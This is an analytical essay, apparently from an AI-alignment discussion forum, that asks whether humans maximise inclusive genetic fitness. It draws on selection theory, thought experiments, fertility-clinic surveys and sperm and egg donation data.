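### Genes A and B

Under natural selection, too, a gene's share of a population can rise while its number of copies falls. A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* quotes TekhneMakre's example of a species with two genes. Organisms that carry gene A reproduce slightly more than those that don't, but each copy of A in the species makes every organism, carrier or not, reproduce slightly less. Carriers of gene B reproduce slightly less than the others, but each copy of B makes every organism reproduce slightly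 more. TekhneMakre concludes that A spreads until every organism has it, even if this drives the species to extinction, and that B disappears.

An example with invented numbers shows how a gene can spread while shrinking its species. Suppose each offspring inherits its genes from a single parent, and carriers of gene A leave 1.1 times as many offspring as non-carriers. Suppose also that A reduces everyone's number of offspring in proportion to how common it is, by up to 20% when all carry it. With 500 carriers and 500 non-carriers, the reduction is 10%. The non-carriers leave 0.9 offspring each, or 450 in total, and the carriers leave 0.99 each, or 495. The species has shrunk from 1,000 to 945, but the share of carriers has risen from 50% to 52.4%. Both trends continue until everyone carries A. Each organism then leaves 0.88 offspring, and the species loses nearly three quarters of its members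 every ten generations. Without A, its numbers would have held steady. A carrier would never have left more offspring by lacking the gene, unless its single copy made a noticeable difference to the whole species.

TekhneMakre adds that the example depends on the species having a niche of fixed size, and that selection comes closer to favouring sheer number while a niche is still filling up. The numbers above don't need that assumption, because A's harm falls equally on carriers and non-carriers and so cancels when we compare them. Tree trunks are a milder real case. A plant with a trunk takes light from its neighbours, but once every plant has one, they all put energy into wood that could have gone into seeds.

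Jacob Cannell, who wrote *Evolution Solved Alignment*, replied that genes and species are both replicators and both evolve. A gene like A can fail in the long run by succeeding too well, so there is pressure at the level of the larger group to guard against it. He pointed to the defences organisms have against transposons (stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome) and retroviruses. Another commenter, who doubted that share is the right measure, described a gene that cuts a population from 1 million to 10 while reaching 100% of it. That gene would get a perfect score on share, but most people would call the result an evolutionary failure.

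The outcome would certainly be bad for the species. But someone had already asked this commenter by what standard it counts as a failure, and an appeal to what most people would call it doesn't supply one. Cannell makes a stronger point, a version of which Kenoubi made under Soares's post. A gene that eliminates its own gene pool won't be found in any living organism, however large its share once was. Share within each species is therefore not enough to explain why the living world contains the species it does.

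TekhneMakre accepted this but replied that brains and other complex mechanisms come almost entirely from the process that depends on relative frequency. That seems right, because selection among individuals acts on thousands of births and deaths in every generation, while a species rarely dies out or splits. Bourrat, in *Levels of Selection Are Artefacts of Different Fitness Temporal Measures*, argues that when we compare individuals and groups in the same environment over the same period, the selection of groups is a by-product of selection among individuals. If so, Cannell and TekhneMakre may be describing one process over different lengths of time, and Cannell's appeal to the long run would then give no independent reason to prefer number to share.

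### What the record can't settle

Some genes that behave like A, known as gene drives, get into more than their fair share of offspring and can spread while harming the organisms that carry them. So within a species, the evidence favours share over number as a description of what selection promotes. It has no bearing on whether the share has to be in DNA.

Nate Soares (So8res) asked in a post whether parents care that their children have genomes. Alex Turner (TurnTrout) replied in the comments that the whole history of selection is compatible with "IGF just for genomes" (IGF is inclusive genetic fitness), and equally compatible with IGF for any information patterns made from parts of your current one. Until very recently, no animal could pass on its genome except in DNA, so the two descriptions never differed for any organism that has lived. Similarly, if a child is praised for picking red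 apples in a garden with no other fruit, we can't tell from the praise whether the rule was "pick apples" or "pick red things".

A commenter under *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* listed several descriptions of what selection has favoured, all of which fit the past equally well. In the first, selection has favoured genes according to how many future copies will exist in literal DNA. In the second, copies inside accurate simulations also count. In the third, so do copies in any format that works like DNA, whatever its chemistry. The commenter says there are infinitely many more. If people replaced their DNA with a synthetic molecule or moved into computers, that would be a triumph under some of these descriptions and a total failure under others.

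Cannell thinks it rather obvious that the information matters and not the medium. He adds that future computers may run simulations of our ancestors, which would preserve and multiply the information in their DNA. The historical record can't support his preference for information, because information and medium always went together in it, and more observations of the same sort won't help. Valuing the information may still be sensible. Soares reaches a similar view about descendants and copies of the genome. He says it is ultimately nonsense to ask which of them evolution "wanted" us to have, because evolution is not the kind of thing that can want.

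Even an instruction to count organisms leaves open how to weight them. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* (tailcalled, 2024) illustrates this with the question of which species has done best. The answer may be *Pelagibacter communis*, a tiny ocean bacterium with about 10^28 members, if every organism counts equally. Plants, and probably trees, come first by mass, and algae and grasses come first by energy flow. One commenter proposed weighting species by the energy they control, including energy from power stations, which puts humans first.

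None of this makes an agent's own goal indefinite. A person who wants a multitude of descendants can say whether uploads would count, even if she has to think about it first. She might want flesh-and-blood descendants with a family resemblance, or she might accept software. But she can't settle the matter by asking what natural selection optimised for. Likewise, "fitness maximiser" describes an agent only once we have said which quantity it maximises.

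### Is fitness a target at all?

Kaj Sotala would say that searching for the right quantity is a mistake. In a comment under *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, he restates his view that genetic fitness is a measure of how strongly selection acts and not the target of selection. He says evolution selects for whatever traits are useful in the current environment. A trait's fitness is a number we can attach to it in that environment, and the number may be very different in another.

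Sotala's main example is the peppered moth. When soot darkened the trees of industrial England, birds found pale moths more easily and dark moths became common. When the air cleared, pale moths took over again. Suppose that each moth in a sooty wood has 300 offspring, of which 1% survive if pale and 1.33% if dark. The fitness of the pale type is then 3 and that of the dark type is 4. Starting from equal numbers, the dark moths make up nearly 90% of the population after seven generations. Sotala argues that the 3 and the 4 measure how strongly the birds favour dark wings. The calculation would be the same if a breeder had picked out the dark moths by hand, but we would then say that he was selecting for darkness, and it would be odd to say that he was selecting for fitness.

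The reply is that the breeder's choice of colour causes the chosen moths to have more offspring, whereas in the wood nobody chooses a colour. Dark wings spread there because they help moths survive and breed, and they stop spreading when they no longer help. Survival and reproduction explain why selection favoured dark wings in one century and pale wings in another, so they are better candidates for the target of selection than either colour. We could describe selection as favouring one complicated trait, "dark on soot, pale on lichen", but if we added a clause for every possible environment, we would end up with something very like fitness.

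Biologists' usage supports both sides. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) examines four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that fitness under each of them can serve as a measure of the intensity of selection, so the basic theory of evolution can do without the word. But Birch, in *Fitness maximization*, notes that evolutionary ecologists often take it for granted that natural selection maximises fitness, and quotes textbooks that say so explicitly. One of them, Roff's from 1992, says that selection maximises "some measure of fitness", which implies that there is a target without specifying it.

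I think the reply better explains why organisms are as they are, while Sotala better describes what we should expect to find in their heads: the drives of an adaptation-executer. But even if Sotala is entirely right, a person could still want fitness for its own sake. Somebody might learn what IGF is from a textbook and set out to raise theirs, just as a runner might try to break a record that was only meant to measure how fast people ran.

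### Whatever persists

Katja Grace reads selection more broadly than anyone discussed so far, as favouring whatever tends to exist. Genes that copy themselves do well by this standard, but so do ideas that stay in people's minds, tools that are easy to copy, and rocks that have rolled to the foot of a mountain. She concludes that humanity may be doing surprisingly well by this standard, since people might go on to settle other galaxies, even if they have small families on the way.

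Critics objected that natural selection doesn't work like this. The equations for changes in gene frequency have no term for total existence, and they allow a gene to spread while its group dies out, as gene A does. Another objection is that surviving and spreading are useful for almost any purpose. An artist, a missionary and a fitness maximiser would all like their projects to last, so people's desire to last doesn't show that they aim at what selection favours.

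The worst problem is that a standard this wide rules out almost nothing. Universes tiled with your DNA or with paperclips would both persist, and the cold, thin gas that may be all that remains at the end would outlast them. A commenter under *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* made a similar complaint about Cannell's talk of information, saying that if "DNA" becomes vague enough, we can interpret almost any future as a success for evolution. Another said that no search can ever fail if you look at the extreme thing it produced and then declare that it was searching for that all along.

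Cannell has a partial answer. He would call it a failure if intelligent species had tended to die out as they became clever enough to stop reproducing, and he sees no sign of that in the archaeological record. His claim therefore has some content, though only about extinction. Grace's standard could also allow for failure if it measured the persistence of some particular thing, such as humanity. But then someone has to choose the thing, and selection in her broad sense doesn't determine which. A person who wanted only that something should persist wouldn't need to have children or do anything else.

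### Which quantity each offer tests

The original tiled universe tests whether you would give up everything for inert copies, in DNA or as information. Refusing puts no limit on how much you value living descendants, because the offer destroys them. The earlier limits, such as the weight of 2.6 on the logarithmic version, therefore apply only to people who think inert copies count. To set limits for anyone else, we need the version with living clones.

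If a woman doesn't mind whether machines fill the empty galaxies with her DNA, that is likewise evidence only about whether she values bare copies. We assumed that any partial terminal value she held would be for such copies when we lowered the probability that she holds one from 50% to about 26%. If she wants living descendants, we should replace the earlier choice between her own DNA and a stranger's with a choice between people descended from her and equally happy people descended from a stranger. Even then, she might prefer her own line out of pride, or because she wants her family's stories to survive.

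That choice doesn't separate number from share, because her own descendants would raise both. A choice between the stranger's descendants and nothing does separate them. Her own number stays the same either way, but her share of humanity's genes falls sharply if the stranger's descendants fill the galaxies. Someone who values only share should want the galaxies left empty. Most people who care about happiness will want them filled, and that preference could hide a small weight on share. But someone who would accept happy strangers of no particular family, and objected only when they all came from her neighbour, would be worth questioning further.

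For the survival of a lineage, the size of the offer matters more than its contents. Someone who wants her line to last should want the first few self-sustaining colonies much more than the billionth, because the first few insure against a disaster on Earth. If she wants the billionth just as much, she values the number of her descendants, not just the survival of her line.

Soares's bargain, in which an entity built from your atoms pursues your IGF, seemed to avoid these choices by leaving the entity to work out what IGF consists of. If the history of selection fits endlessly many answers, the entity can't work it out, and somebody has to tell it what to count before it starts. That instruction matters to an agent that values living descendants, because an entity told to count DNA molecules would take those descendants apart to make more of them.

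## Separating the genes from the child

Nearly everyone who has ever wanted a child has had to pass on their genes to get one. Wanting children and wanting genetic descendants have therefore usually led to the same choices, so we can't tell from birth records which of the two a parent wanted. Some thought experiments separate these wishes, either by removing the genes and keeping the child or by keeping the genes and making the child's life worse. Couples at fertility clinics can face a real choice of this sort, because they can use donated eggs or sperm to have a child without one partner's genes.

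### Children without DNA

So8res asks whether you would protest that almost all the value at stake was being destroyed if your children were going to "transition to silicon", so that computers did the work their cells do now. He expects that you would go on loving them, and concludes that what parents care about can differ from genetic fitness.

An agent that valued the genome as information might not object either, if the children took a copy of their sequence along. But if they left the sequence behind, a fitness maximiser would regard the move as no better than the children dying before having offspring. Most parents surely wouldn't see it that way, so they aren't fitness maximisers.

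But the question is about "almost all" the value, so a parent can answer no and still care a good deal about genes. Suppose 60% of what a mother values in her son is his happiness, character and company, and 40% is the genetic link. If he moves to silicon, she loses that 40%. This is a serious loss, but she can truthfully say that most of what she valued remains.

It also matters that the children already exist. Parents who love a child will usually go on loving it whatever happens to its cells. A man who refused to adopt because he badly wanted genetic descendants might still love his daughter just as much after she moves to silicon. To find out why he wanted a daughter, we would have to offer him the choice before she was conceived.

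One parent, PashaKamyshev, replied under the post that he obviously does care that his children have genomes. He also said that he doesn't think people without genomes are a real possibility, dislikes genetic engineering and doubts that anyone could ever move a mind into a computer. A parent who thinks that moving his children's minds into a computer would kill them would object even if he cared little about genes, so his answer is only weak evidence that he values their genomes for their own sake.

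Yudkowsky made a more attractive offer in an argument with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He would replace all the DNA in your children's cells with a sturdier material that doesn't build up damage as they age. The children would still be similar to you, but much healthier, a bit smarter and a bit more cheerful. Yudkowsky thinks many people who want children would accept, because they would get more of what they want from having children. Patel said he would accept, but he expected most people to refuse.

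Yudkowsky thinks people would refuse because the offer sounds weird, and that it would sound less weird to them if they were more intelligent. This is hard to test, because he could say that anyone who refused wasn't intelligent enough yet. He also suggests assuming that the offer is credible and that all your friends have already accepted it for their own children. This suggestion is better, though some parents might then accept just to fit in.

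Patel preferred to judge by what people have done so far, which is to keep having children in surroundings very unlike those of their ancestors. Yudkowsky replied that nobody has yet offered people what they want from children without the DNA. He is right that births can't settle the question while children come with their parents' genes. But for the same reason, his confidence about what parents would choose rests on a guess, supported by the effort people already put into their children's health.

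Even if parents accepted, they might still value the genetic link. Suppose the improvements in the child are worth 20 to a mother. She will accept as long as the link is worth less than 20 to her. If the new material only saved the child from one cold a year, which was worth 1 to her, her acceptance would show that the link was worth less than 1. We therefore learn more from an acceptance when the child gains less. Accepting Yudkowsky's generous terms would show that parents care more about their children's health than about DNA, but they could still place some terminal value on having genetic descendants.

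### Does a rewritten genome still count?

A LessWrong writer objected that Yudkowsky's example misdescribes what evolution optimises for. On this view, bodies are vehicles for genes, genes are only vehicles for information, and DNA is a convenient molecule for storing that information. If children made with the new material survive and reproduce as well as before, everything relevant to selection has been kept, even if the old sequence is gone. Parents who accept the offer would still be doing what evolution favours.

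The objection works if technicians copy the sequence into the new material letter by letter. An agent that valued its genetic information would lose nothing, and it might gain if healthier children had more children of their own. It would accept as readily as a parent who didn't care about genes, so we couldn't tell the two apart. Patel made much the same point, and Yudkowsky answered that he had in mind a total rewrite, which would not preserve the information.

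If the rewrite is total, the objection doesn't show that the parents value their own genetic fitness. IGF depends on the variants that distinguish your family from other people, and the rewrite removes them. If all that mattered was the ability to survive and reproduce, a stranger's equally fertile child would carry the relevant information as well as yours does, and you would have no genetic reason to prefer your own child's success.

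The writer may still be right that selection would continue with whatever heritable material the children had, but Yudkowsky's offer tests what parents want. Someone who wanted to spread self-copying information would ask how reliably the new material copies itself and how many grandchildren to expect. A parent who accepted because the child would be healthy might never think to ask either question.

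Some people may want to keep only part of the genome. Shoshannah Tekofsky wrote under Soares's post that she identifies with a "bloodline" that runs through several generations, but that her mediocre eyesight isn't part of it. She could consistently accept a rewrite that preserved the family traits she cares about and gave her children better eyes. But a variant for poor eyesight counts as much toward IGF as any other. Tekofsky may want her line to continue for its own sake, but that is not a terminal value for IGF.

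### More descendants with worse lives

Rob Bensinger proposed the opposite test in his exchange with Tekofsky. Besides asking about many poor children with few options, he wondered whether making children less happy, less intelligent or less psychologically stable might sometimes lead them to have more offspring and, if so, whether parents who say they want lots of descendants would do it.

Suppose a couple can have either two children who will live comfortably and have two children each, or six who will be poor and miserable but have three each. The couple would have four grandchildren in the first case and eighteen in the second. Suppose also that these numbers are certain and that later generations do equally well either way. A fitness maximiser would choose the six miserable children, because it would care about their misery only if that reduced the number of descendants.

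Most parents would find the plan revolting, which counts against the maximiser claim but not the partial-value claim, since the latter allows that parents also care about their children's happiness. If each extra grandchild adds w to the plan's value for a parent, and the children's misery subtracts 100, then the parent's choice depends on w. When w is 5, the fourteen extra grandchildren add 70, so the total is −30 and the parent refuses. When w is 8, they add 112, so the total is 12 and the parent accepts. The parent may well feel revulsion in both cases, since the children suffer just as much. A parent who feels revulsion and refuses could therefore have any w below about 7, including zero.

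Tekofsky replied that poorer parents do tend to have as many children as they can, whatever the consequences, while richer parents don't. She suggested that richer parents may overestimate how much a good start in life adds to their IGF, which would make them bad optimisers but still optimisers. She also mentioned Dutch families whose wealth dates from the golden age 400 years ago and has grown with each generation, and suggested that rich parents may be trying to put one or two children in that position. Another commenter, tailcalled, thought that parents spend far more on each child than makes sense for IGF, now that so few children die.

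A mistaken belief can't explain revulsion at a plan that parents know would give them more descendants. Tekofsky offers a better defence when she remarks that someone can know the best action and be too frightened to take it. A maximiser with an inherited horror of making children suffer might be unable to go through with the plan. If we offered to remove that horror, a maximiser would be glad to lose a feeling that had deprived it of fourteen grandchildren, whereas most parents would think that losing it would make them worse people.

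Martin Randall raised a different difficulty under So8res's post. Socially unacceptable answers hurt a person's reproductive prospects, so a maximiser would deny being one. The problem is especially serious here because few answers are less acceptable than admitting you are willing to make your children miserable. Alex Flint replied that we can still ask ourselves the question in private. Randall thought that people might deceive themselves too, since nobody is a perfect liar. If so, a maximiser would give the same answers as everyone else even in private, and we need to look at what people choose instead.

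### What infertile couples want, and what they would give up for it

Adoption is usually a last resort, which Jacob Cannell takes as evidence that people care about their bloodlines. Fertility patients do mostly prefer a genetic child. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for patient-centered fertility treatment*, one couple, Danny and Kaye, dismissed any treatment that used other people's genetic material. Other patients preferred their own eggs and sperm but would consider a donor's if treatment failed.

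Hendriks, Peeraer and colleagues (2017), in *The importance of genetic parenthood for infertile men and women*, measured how common the preference is. They sent questionnaires to both partners in 201 heterosexual couples just after their first consultation at one of two Belgian clinics, and 104 women and 91 men replied. About 98% preferred a child genetically their own. For 30% of the women and 42% of the men this was crucial, meaning they wanted no other kind of child. Another 36% of the women and 26% of the men would consider a child who wasn't genetically theirs if they had no alternative.

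These answers come from people who had sought treatment. Only half of those approached replied, and about 95% had no reason to think they couldn't have a genetic child. Women who did have such a reason attached less importance to the genetic link. The preference also seems to vary between countries. Hendriks and colleagues cite surveys in which 35% of the Swedish public and 78% of the Canadian public thought a genetic tie important.

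*The relative importance of genetic parenthood* (2019) reports an experiment in which 173 Dutch and Belgian patients with severe infertility chose between imaginary treatments. The treatments differed in cost, pregnancy rate, risks to mother and child, whether they cured the infertility, and whether the child would be genetically the patient's own. From many such choices, researchers can work out how much weight people give to each feature, and so what they would give up to have a genetic child. Just asking people whether they prefer a genetic child doesn't show this.

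The study found no clear effect of genetic parenthood on which treatment patients preferred. It also estimated what would persuade them to give up the genetic link, such as a €3,500 lower cost, an 18% higher pregnancy rate, or a 3.6% lower risk to the child's health. Because the effect was unclear, these estimates can only be rough, but they suggest that the typical patient would give up the link for much less than someone who described it as crucial would.

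The two results can both be right, just as someone who always prefers a window seat may still refuse to pay ten euros for one. The patients in the experiment had severe infertility, and some may already have got used to the idea of a donor. But their choices count heavily against the idea that genetic fitness usually dominates the wish for a child. They are weaker evidence on whether it has any weight, because a few people who care about it a great deal might not show up in the average.

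### Wishes that come with the genes

People can want a genetic child for reasons other than spreading their genes. Hendriks and colleagues asked respondents to rate 30 possible reasons, then grouped the reasons and converted the ratings to a scale of 0 (not important), 3.3 (slightly important), 6.7 (important) and 10 (of the utmost importance). The table pairs some of the results with ways to satisfy each wish without passing on your genes.

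| Wish | How to satisfy it without your genes | Related result in Hendriks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| To pass on your genes | Impossible | 3.5, for a group that includes carrying on genes and bloodline |
| To see yourself in the child | A donor who resembles you | Included in the same 3.5 |
| To have made the child | Pregnancy with a donated egg, perhaps | 6.1, for a group that includes conceiving through sex and a child who unites the couple |
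| To have others accept you as the parent | Friends and relatives who treat the child as yours | 1.0, for avoiding stigma |
| To be certain that nobody can dispute your parenthood | A law that gives donors no claim | 4.4, for avoiding legal doubt and outside interference |

The score of 3.5 covers the wish to pass on genes together with other reasons, such as wanting to know that you are fertile, wanting to maintain your ethnic group and expecting a child with your genes to contribute to society. Respondents may also have given a low rating to a reason that sounds vain. In the 154 earlier studies that the researchers reviewed, carrying on one's genes and bloodline was the most common reason for wanting a genetic child, appearing in 28 of them. So people often say they have this wish, but they may have it because they want something of themselves to survive their death.

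Respondents were also more likely to say that a genetic link to the child was crucial for their partner than for themselves. Among the men, 51% wanted only a child who was genetically their partner's, and 42% wanted only a child who was genetically their own. A child who is your partner's but not yours adds nothing to your IGF. Hendriks and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate how much the link matters to their partner, or may hope that it will keep the partner committed to the family. A fitness maximiser could also care about a partner's commitment, but only for the sake of children who carried its own genes, so it would never put the partner's genetic link ahead of its own.

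Parents also have other preferences about genes that make no difference to their own IGF. In *Single fathers' experiences of using egg donation and surrogacy*, the fathers often preferred to get the egg from a separate donor so that the surrogate wouldn't be the baby's genetic mother. The father supplies half the genes whichever woman supplies the egg. One man said he felt more comfortable if the surrogate was growing his baby and not giving him hers, which is a worry about whose child it would be.

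*‘Doing’ kinship* reports interviews with heterosexual parents who had conceived using donor sperm. Most thought genetics was irrelevant to being a parent and to bonding with their children. But most thought it was relevant to how similar father and child would be, and wanted the same donor for all their children. Using one donor makes the children full siblings, but the father still has no genetic descendants, and the mother has no more than she would with different donors.

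Many people also want the genetic link as a means to something else. Hendriks and colleagues asked about 51 reasons for having a child that don't strictly require a genetic one, and whether a child who wasn't genetically theirs could fulfil them. About half the respondents thought they would need a genetic child to fulfil at least one of the reasons to do with a child's love, and this group rated those reasons 7.8 on average. For them the link's value is partly instrumental, like the penicillin's. Their wish for it could weaken if they learned new information, such as the experience of the parents who found that genetics made no difference to bonding.

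### Babies switched at birth

Parents who learn that a hospital gave them the wrong baby find out something about the child's genes, but the child hasn't changed. The switch needn't lower their inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), since their genetic child counts for just as much if it does equally well in the other family. Any distress they feel therefore doesn't by itself show that they value passing on their genes.

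A fitness maximiser would therefore see little to grieve over if its genetic child was healthy and likely to have children. It might even prefer to leave the children switched if the other family was richer. Parents who grieve for the years they missed, or fear losing the child they raised, are concerned with relationships. A wish to meet the genetic child could come from valuing the genes, but it could also come from curiosity, or worry about a child they had meant to look after.

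A mix-up at a fertility clinic can leave a man with no genetic child anywhere if the clinic fails to use his sperm. *In vitro fertilisation mix-ups and contested parenthood* describes a decision by Singapore's Court of Appeal that people can sue for "loss of genetic affinity" if such a mistake gives them a child with unintended genetic relations. The court treated the missing genetic link as a harm in itself. However, the article connects the importance of genetic ties with identity, heritage and belonging to a family, so the decision doesn't imply that the parents wanted more copies of their genes.

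### Does a genetic tie have value in itself?

Philosophers disagree about whether people are right to care about genetic ties. In *Family History* (2005), David Velleman argues that they are, because knowing our relatives, above all our parents, gives us irreplaceable self-knowledge in working out who we are. We recognise ourselves in people who are like us in ways we couldn't put into words, and their lives give us a story in which to place our own. He concludes that it is wrong to create children intending them to be cut off from their biological relatives, as happens with anonymous donors.

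Velleman distinguishes adoption from donor conception. Adoptive parents help a child who has already lost its biological family, whereas *Family History* describes people who use a donor as arranging that loss before conception because it suits them. He thinks they then need an ideology in which biological ties have no meaning, though he admits that these remarks are polemical.

*Family, Ancestry and Self* summarises Velleman's position as the view that, other things being equal, biological parents should raise their children. Haslanger rejects his premise that acquaintance with biological relatives is a basic good. The premise looks too strong. Most people probably draw on their biological family history to understand themselves, but it doesn't follow that they would fail to understand themselves without it. An adopted girl might recognise her own stubbornness in an unrelated aunt, and find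 a place in the history of the family that raised her.

*Postmenopausal Motherhood Reloaded* summarises Neil Levy and Lotz's criticism of parents' reasons for wanting a genetic child. Some couples want one because it would embody their love, trust and commitment. Levy and Lotz reply that couples express these things through the decision to raise a child together, not through the child's genes, and that they can make this decision whatever the child's genetic relation to them. They add that emphasising the genetic link is harmful because it encourages parents to think of children as property and of a genetic child as more theirs than any other.

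Their argument is convincing against couples who want a genetic link as an expression of love, if raising a child together expresses it equally well. It is less convincing against couples who find meaning in the mixing of their genes itself. *Biogenetic ties and parent‐child relationships* quotes Heidi Mertes, who grants that shared genes have added value, including the romantic idea of two genomes combined in one new person. She still holds that a good relationship with a child neither requires a genetic link nor follows from one.

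Neither side's argument depends on whether anyone values reproduction terminally. A man who wants genetic descendants for their own sake could agree with everything Levy and Lotz say about love and still want them, because he never wanted them as a sign of love. They could call his wish possessive or foolish without showing that he lacks it. Velleman values biological ties for the self-knowledge they make possible, so by the definitions used here he values them instrumentally, even if nothing else could provide it. His conclusion also goes against genetic fitness in one respect, since he condemns anonymous donation, which can raise a man's IGF.

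## What people do when they could have more genetic descendants

Sperm banks pay the men they accept as donors, and other people raise any children that result. A man trying to maximise his genetic fitness would be eager to donate. In a comment on So8res's post, TekhneMakre called the fact that banks pay donors, rather than the reverse, a blatant sign that men don't maximise their inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), and asked how many have even had their sperm tested. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same argument about sperm and egg banks, and adds that people compete far harder for promotions and places at Ivy League universities than for chances to donate.

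Cryos International, which runs sperm and egg banks in Denmark and the United States, paid men about €65–70 per ejaculate in 2018 and 2019. It paid women $5,000 or more each time they donated eggs, which involves weeks of preparation and a medical procedure.

A price like this is what it takes to recruit the last donor a bank needs, and other donors may accept less. *Attitudes of sperm donors towards offspring, identity release and extended genetic screening* (Pennings, Mocanu and Herrmann, 2021) reports a survey of 233 active donors at Cryos. Without payment, 20.6% would carry on, 45.5% would stop and the rest didn't know. So some men would donate for nothing, but apparently too few to meet demand. Britain opened a National Sperm Bank in 2014 to relieve its shortage. It closed in under two years with eight donors, according to *A comparison of the characteristics, motivations, preferences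 and expectations of men donating* (Graham, Freeman and Jadva, 2019). If even one man in a hundred had wanted as many genetic descendants as possible, the bank should have had many more donors.

### How much do rejections explain?

Martin Randall replied to TekhneMakre that sperm banks accept only 1–10% of applicants and that customers pass over many of those accepted. Donors also have to give sperm regularly and abstain from orgasm in between, which can make it harder to find a partner. He still counted the lack of donors as evidence that people don't maximise their number of genetic descendants, but weaker evidence than it first appears.

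His figure is well supported. Pacey, Pennings and colleagues (2023), in *An analysis of the outcome of 11 712 men*, traced everyone who applied to Cryos in 2018 and 2019. Only 444 men, or 3.79%, produced sperm that the bank could release for use. The rate was 6.53% in Denmark and 1.03% in the United States. All the authors worked for Cryos or sat on its advisory committee, though that is unlikely to affect simple counts. A clinic in Newcastle had accepted almost the same proportion, 3.63%. One in Henan, China, accepted 23%, but that figure excludes men who failed the basic requirements.

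However, most of the men Cryos lost dropped out rather than being rejected. About 55% of applicants withdrew, stopped answering, missed an appointment or never returned a questionnaire. The bank turned down about 40%, for health or genetic reasons, for failing the basic criteria, or because too few of their sperm survived freezing. It accepted about 8% of the men who didn't drop out.

The bank sent a medical questionnaire to 4,659 men whose sperm had passed the freezing test, and 2,042 of them withdrew or didn't reply. Pacey and colleagues suggest that some Americans only wanted a free semen analysis, or worried that their answers might affect their health insurance. A fitness maximiser would have completed the questionnaire despite such concerns, even if that meant giving false answers.

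We can estimate how much the low acceptance rate weakens the inference from not applying. Suppose an accepted donor would have ten genetic children, each adding 1 to F, his fitness in the earlier formula. Suppose the time and embarrassment of applying are a burden of 1 to him, and donating is a further burden of 10, after allowing for the pay. If the bank accepted everyone, he would bear a burden of 11 for ten children, so not applying would mean that w, the weight he gives to his fitness, was below 1.1. At an acceptance rate of 3.79%, he can expect 0.38 children and a burden of 1.38, so w could be as high as 3.6 and he still might not apply.

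His chances of success are 26 times worse, but the limit on w rises only about threefold because men whom the bank rejects never bear the burden of donating. The limit is about 2.5 at the Danish rate and about 11 at the American rate. The woman in the earlier example would decline a third child at any w below 5. If we can compare their scales at all, we learn more about w from a Danish man who doesn't apply than from her decision to stop at two, and less from an American man who doesn't apply.

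Rejections by sperm banks don't support the claim that people are fitness maximisers. A fitness maximiser wouldn't mind embarrassment, so it would apply even if its chances were one in a hundred, unless it had a better use for the time. People accept similar odds for things they want. Tens of thousands of teenagers spend years preparing to apply to Harvard, which admits about 4% of its applicants, but few men seem to prepare to apply to a sperm bank.

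A man rejected by the banks can also look for recipients online. Freeman, Jadva and colleagues (2016), in *Online sperm donation*, studied Pride Angel, a British website that connects donors with people who want sperm. It had 5,299 registered donors and 17,367 people looking for one, and didn't require medical screening. Of the 383 men surveyed, 18% had at least one child through the site, and these men typically had three. This route is risky because British law may treat a private donor as the legal father and make him pay for the child. But recipients outnumbered donors by more than three to one, so a shortage of people wanting sperm didn't keep most men away.

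In that survey, 48% of the heterosexual men said they would prefer "natural insemination", the websites' term for sex. A fitness maximiser would prefer whichever method was likely to produce more children. Some of these men may have believed that sex works better, but we would also expect someone who values proxies to prefer sex.

Egg banks are even more selective. Pacey, Lassen and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of the outcome of 2,443 women applying to be donors*, found that 61 applicants to Cryos in Florida (2.5%) had eggs frozen for use. About half failed the initial screening, which required applicants to be 18 to 30 years old, at least five feet tall and within a certain range of body mass. Only 26% dropped out, compared with 61% of the men who applied to the bank in the United States. A woman who was accepted could donate up to six times, and one or two recipients would typically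 use each donation. She could therefore earn at least $30,000 and perhaps have half a dozen genetic children without being pregnant. A maximiser who met the criteria would accept the medical risks to do this.

A woman who didn't meet them could ask her brothers to donate sperm. In a comment on So8res's post, Thomas Kwa lists this among several strategies that women who want children almost never try. A brother's child counts half as much towards her IGF as her own, so ten children from his donations would raise it as much as five more of her own.

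### What donors say they want

In the survey by Pennings and colleagues, 90% of the donors said they wanted to help childless people and 63% said they wanted to earn money. Only 5% gave money as their sole reason. But the questionnaire didn't list passing on genes as a reason. Only four men ticked "other", though people often ignore that box.

Freeman and colleagues and Graham and colleagues did include this reason among those that men rated from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important). The table gives the median ratings. The second and third groups of men come from the same survey, so they are not independent.

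| Who answered | Helping others | Payment | Passing on my genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 donors at the London Sperm Bank (Graham and colleagues) | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 70 online donors who had fathered a child (Graham and colleagues) | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 383 men registered as donors online (Freeman and colleagues) | 5 | 2 | 4 |

A median of 4 means that at least half of the men who rated this reason gave it a 4 or a 5. Many donors therefore say that passing on their genes matters to them, and those at the London Sperm Bank rated it above the money. An Austrian survey, *Worlds apart or two sides of the same coin?*, found that passing on genes mattered more to people who were willing to donate than to people who had doubts, while altruism mattered more to the doubtful. We wouldn't particularly expect this link with willingness if passing on genes were only a respectable-sounding reason that men add afterwards.

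I think these surveys are modest evidence that the partial-value claim is true of some donors, but they don't show that the men want to pass on their genes for its own sake. A man might rate passing on his genes a 4 as a reason for donating because he feels flattered that strangers would choose him. Giving a rating also required no sacrifice, and only 29% of the London donors who received the survey completed it.

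The evidence is weaker for women. *Psychosocial aspects of identity-release gamete donation*, a review, reports that egg donors are less likely than sperm donors to mention spreading their genes. In *Indian egg donors’ characteristics, motivations and feelings towards the recipient*, 18 of the 25 women said their main reason for donating was financial need.

A large number of donations doesn't reveal a man's motive either. *Sperm and oocyte donors' experiences of anonymous donation and subsequent contact* (2011) surveyed 63 sperm donors who had joined a register to make contact with their offspring. They had donated between 1 and 950 times, with a median of 100, and gave payment and helping others as their main reasons. The number of children a donor would accept may be more informative. Nearly half the men in the survey by Pennings and colleagues thought a hundred or more acceptable or set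 no limit, whereas 19% would stop at ten or fewer. A fitness maximiser wouldn't set a limit, but a man who accepts a hundred children may just not mind how many there are.

### Births and contraception

Most people never consider donating to a sperm bank, but nearly everyone makes some decision about having children. The United Nations estimated in *World Population Prospects 2024* that women worldwide were having about 2.3 children each, down from about five in the 1960s. More than half of countries were below 2.1, the number needed to keep a population steady without migration. South Korea's official figure for 2024 was 0.75.

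Part of this fall is compatible with maximising, since when fewer children die, parents need fewer births to end up with the same number of adult children. But child deaths haven't fallen nearly enough to offset a halving of births, and a maximiser would respond to safer childhoods by raising more children.

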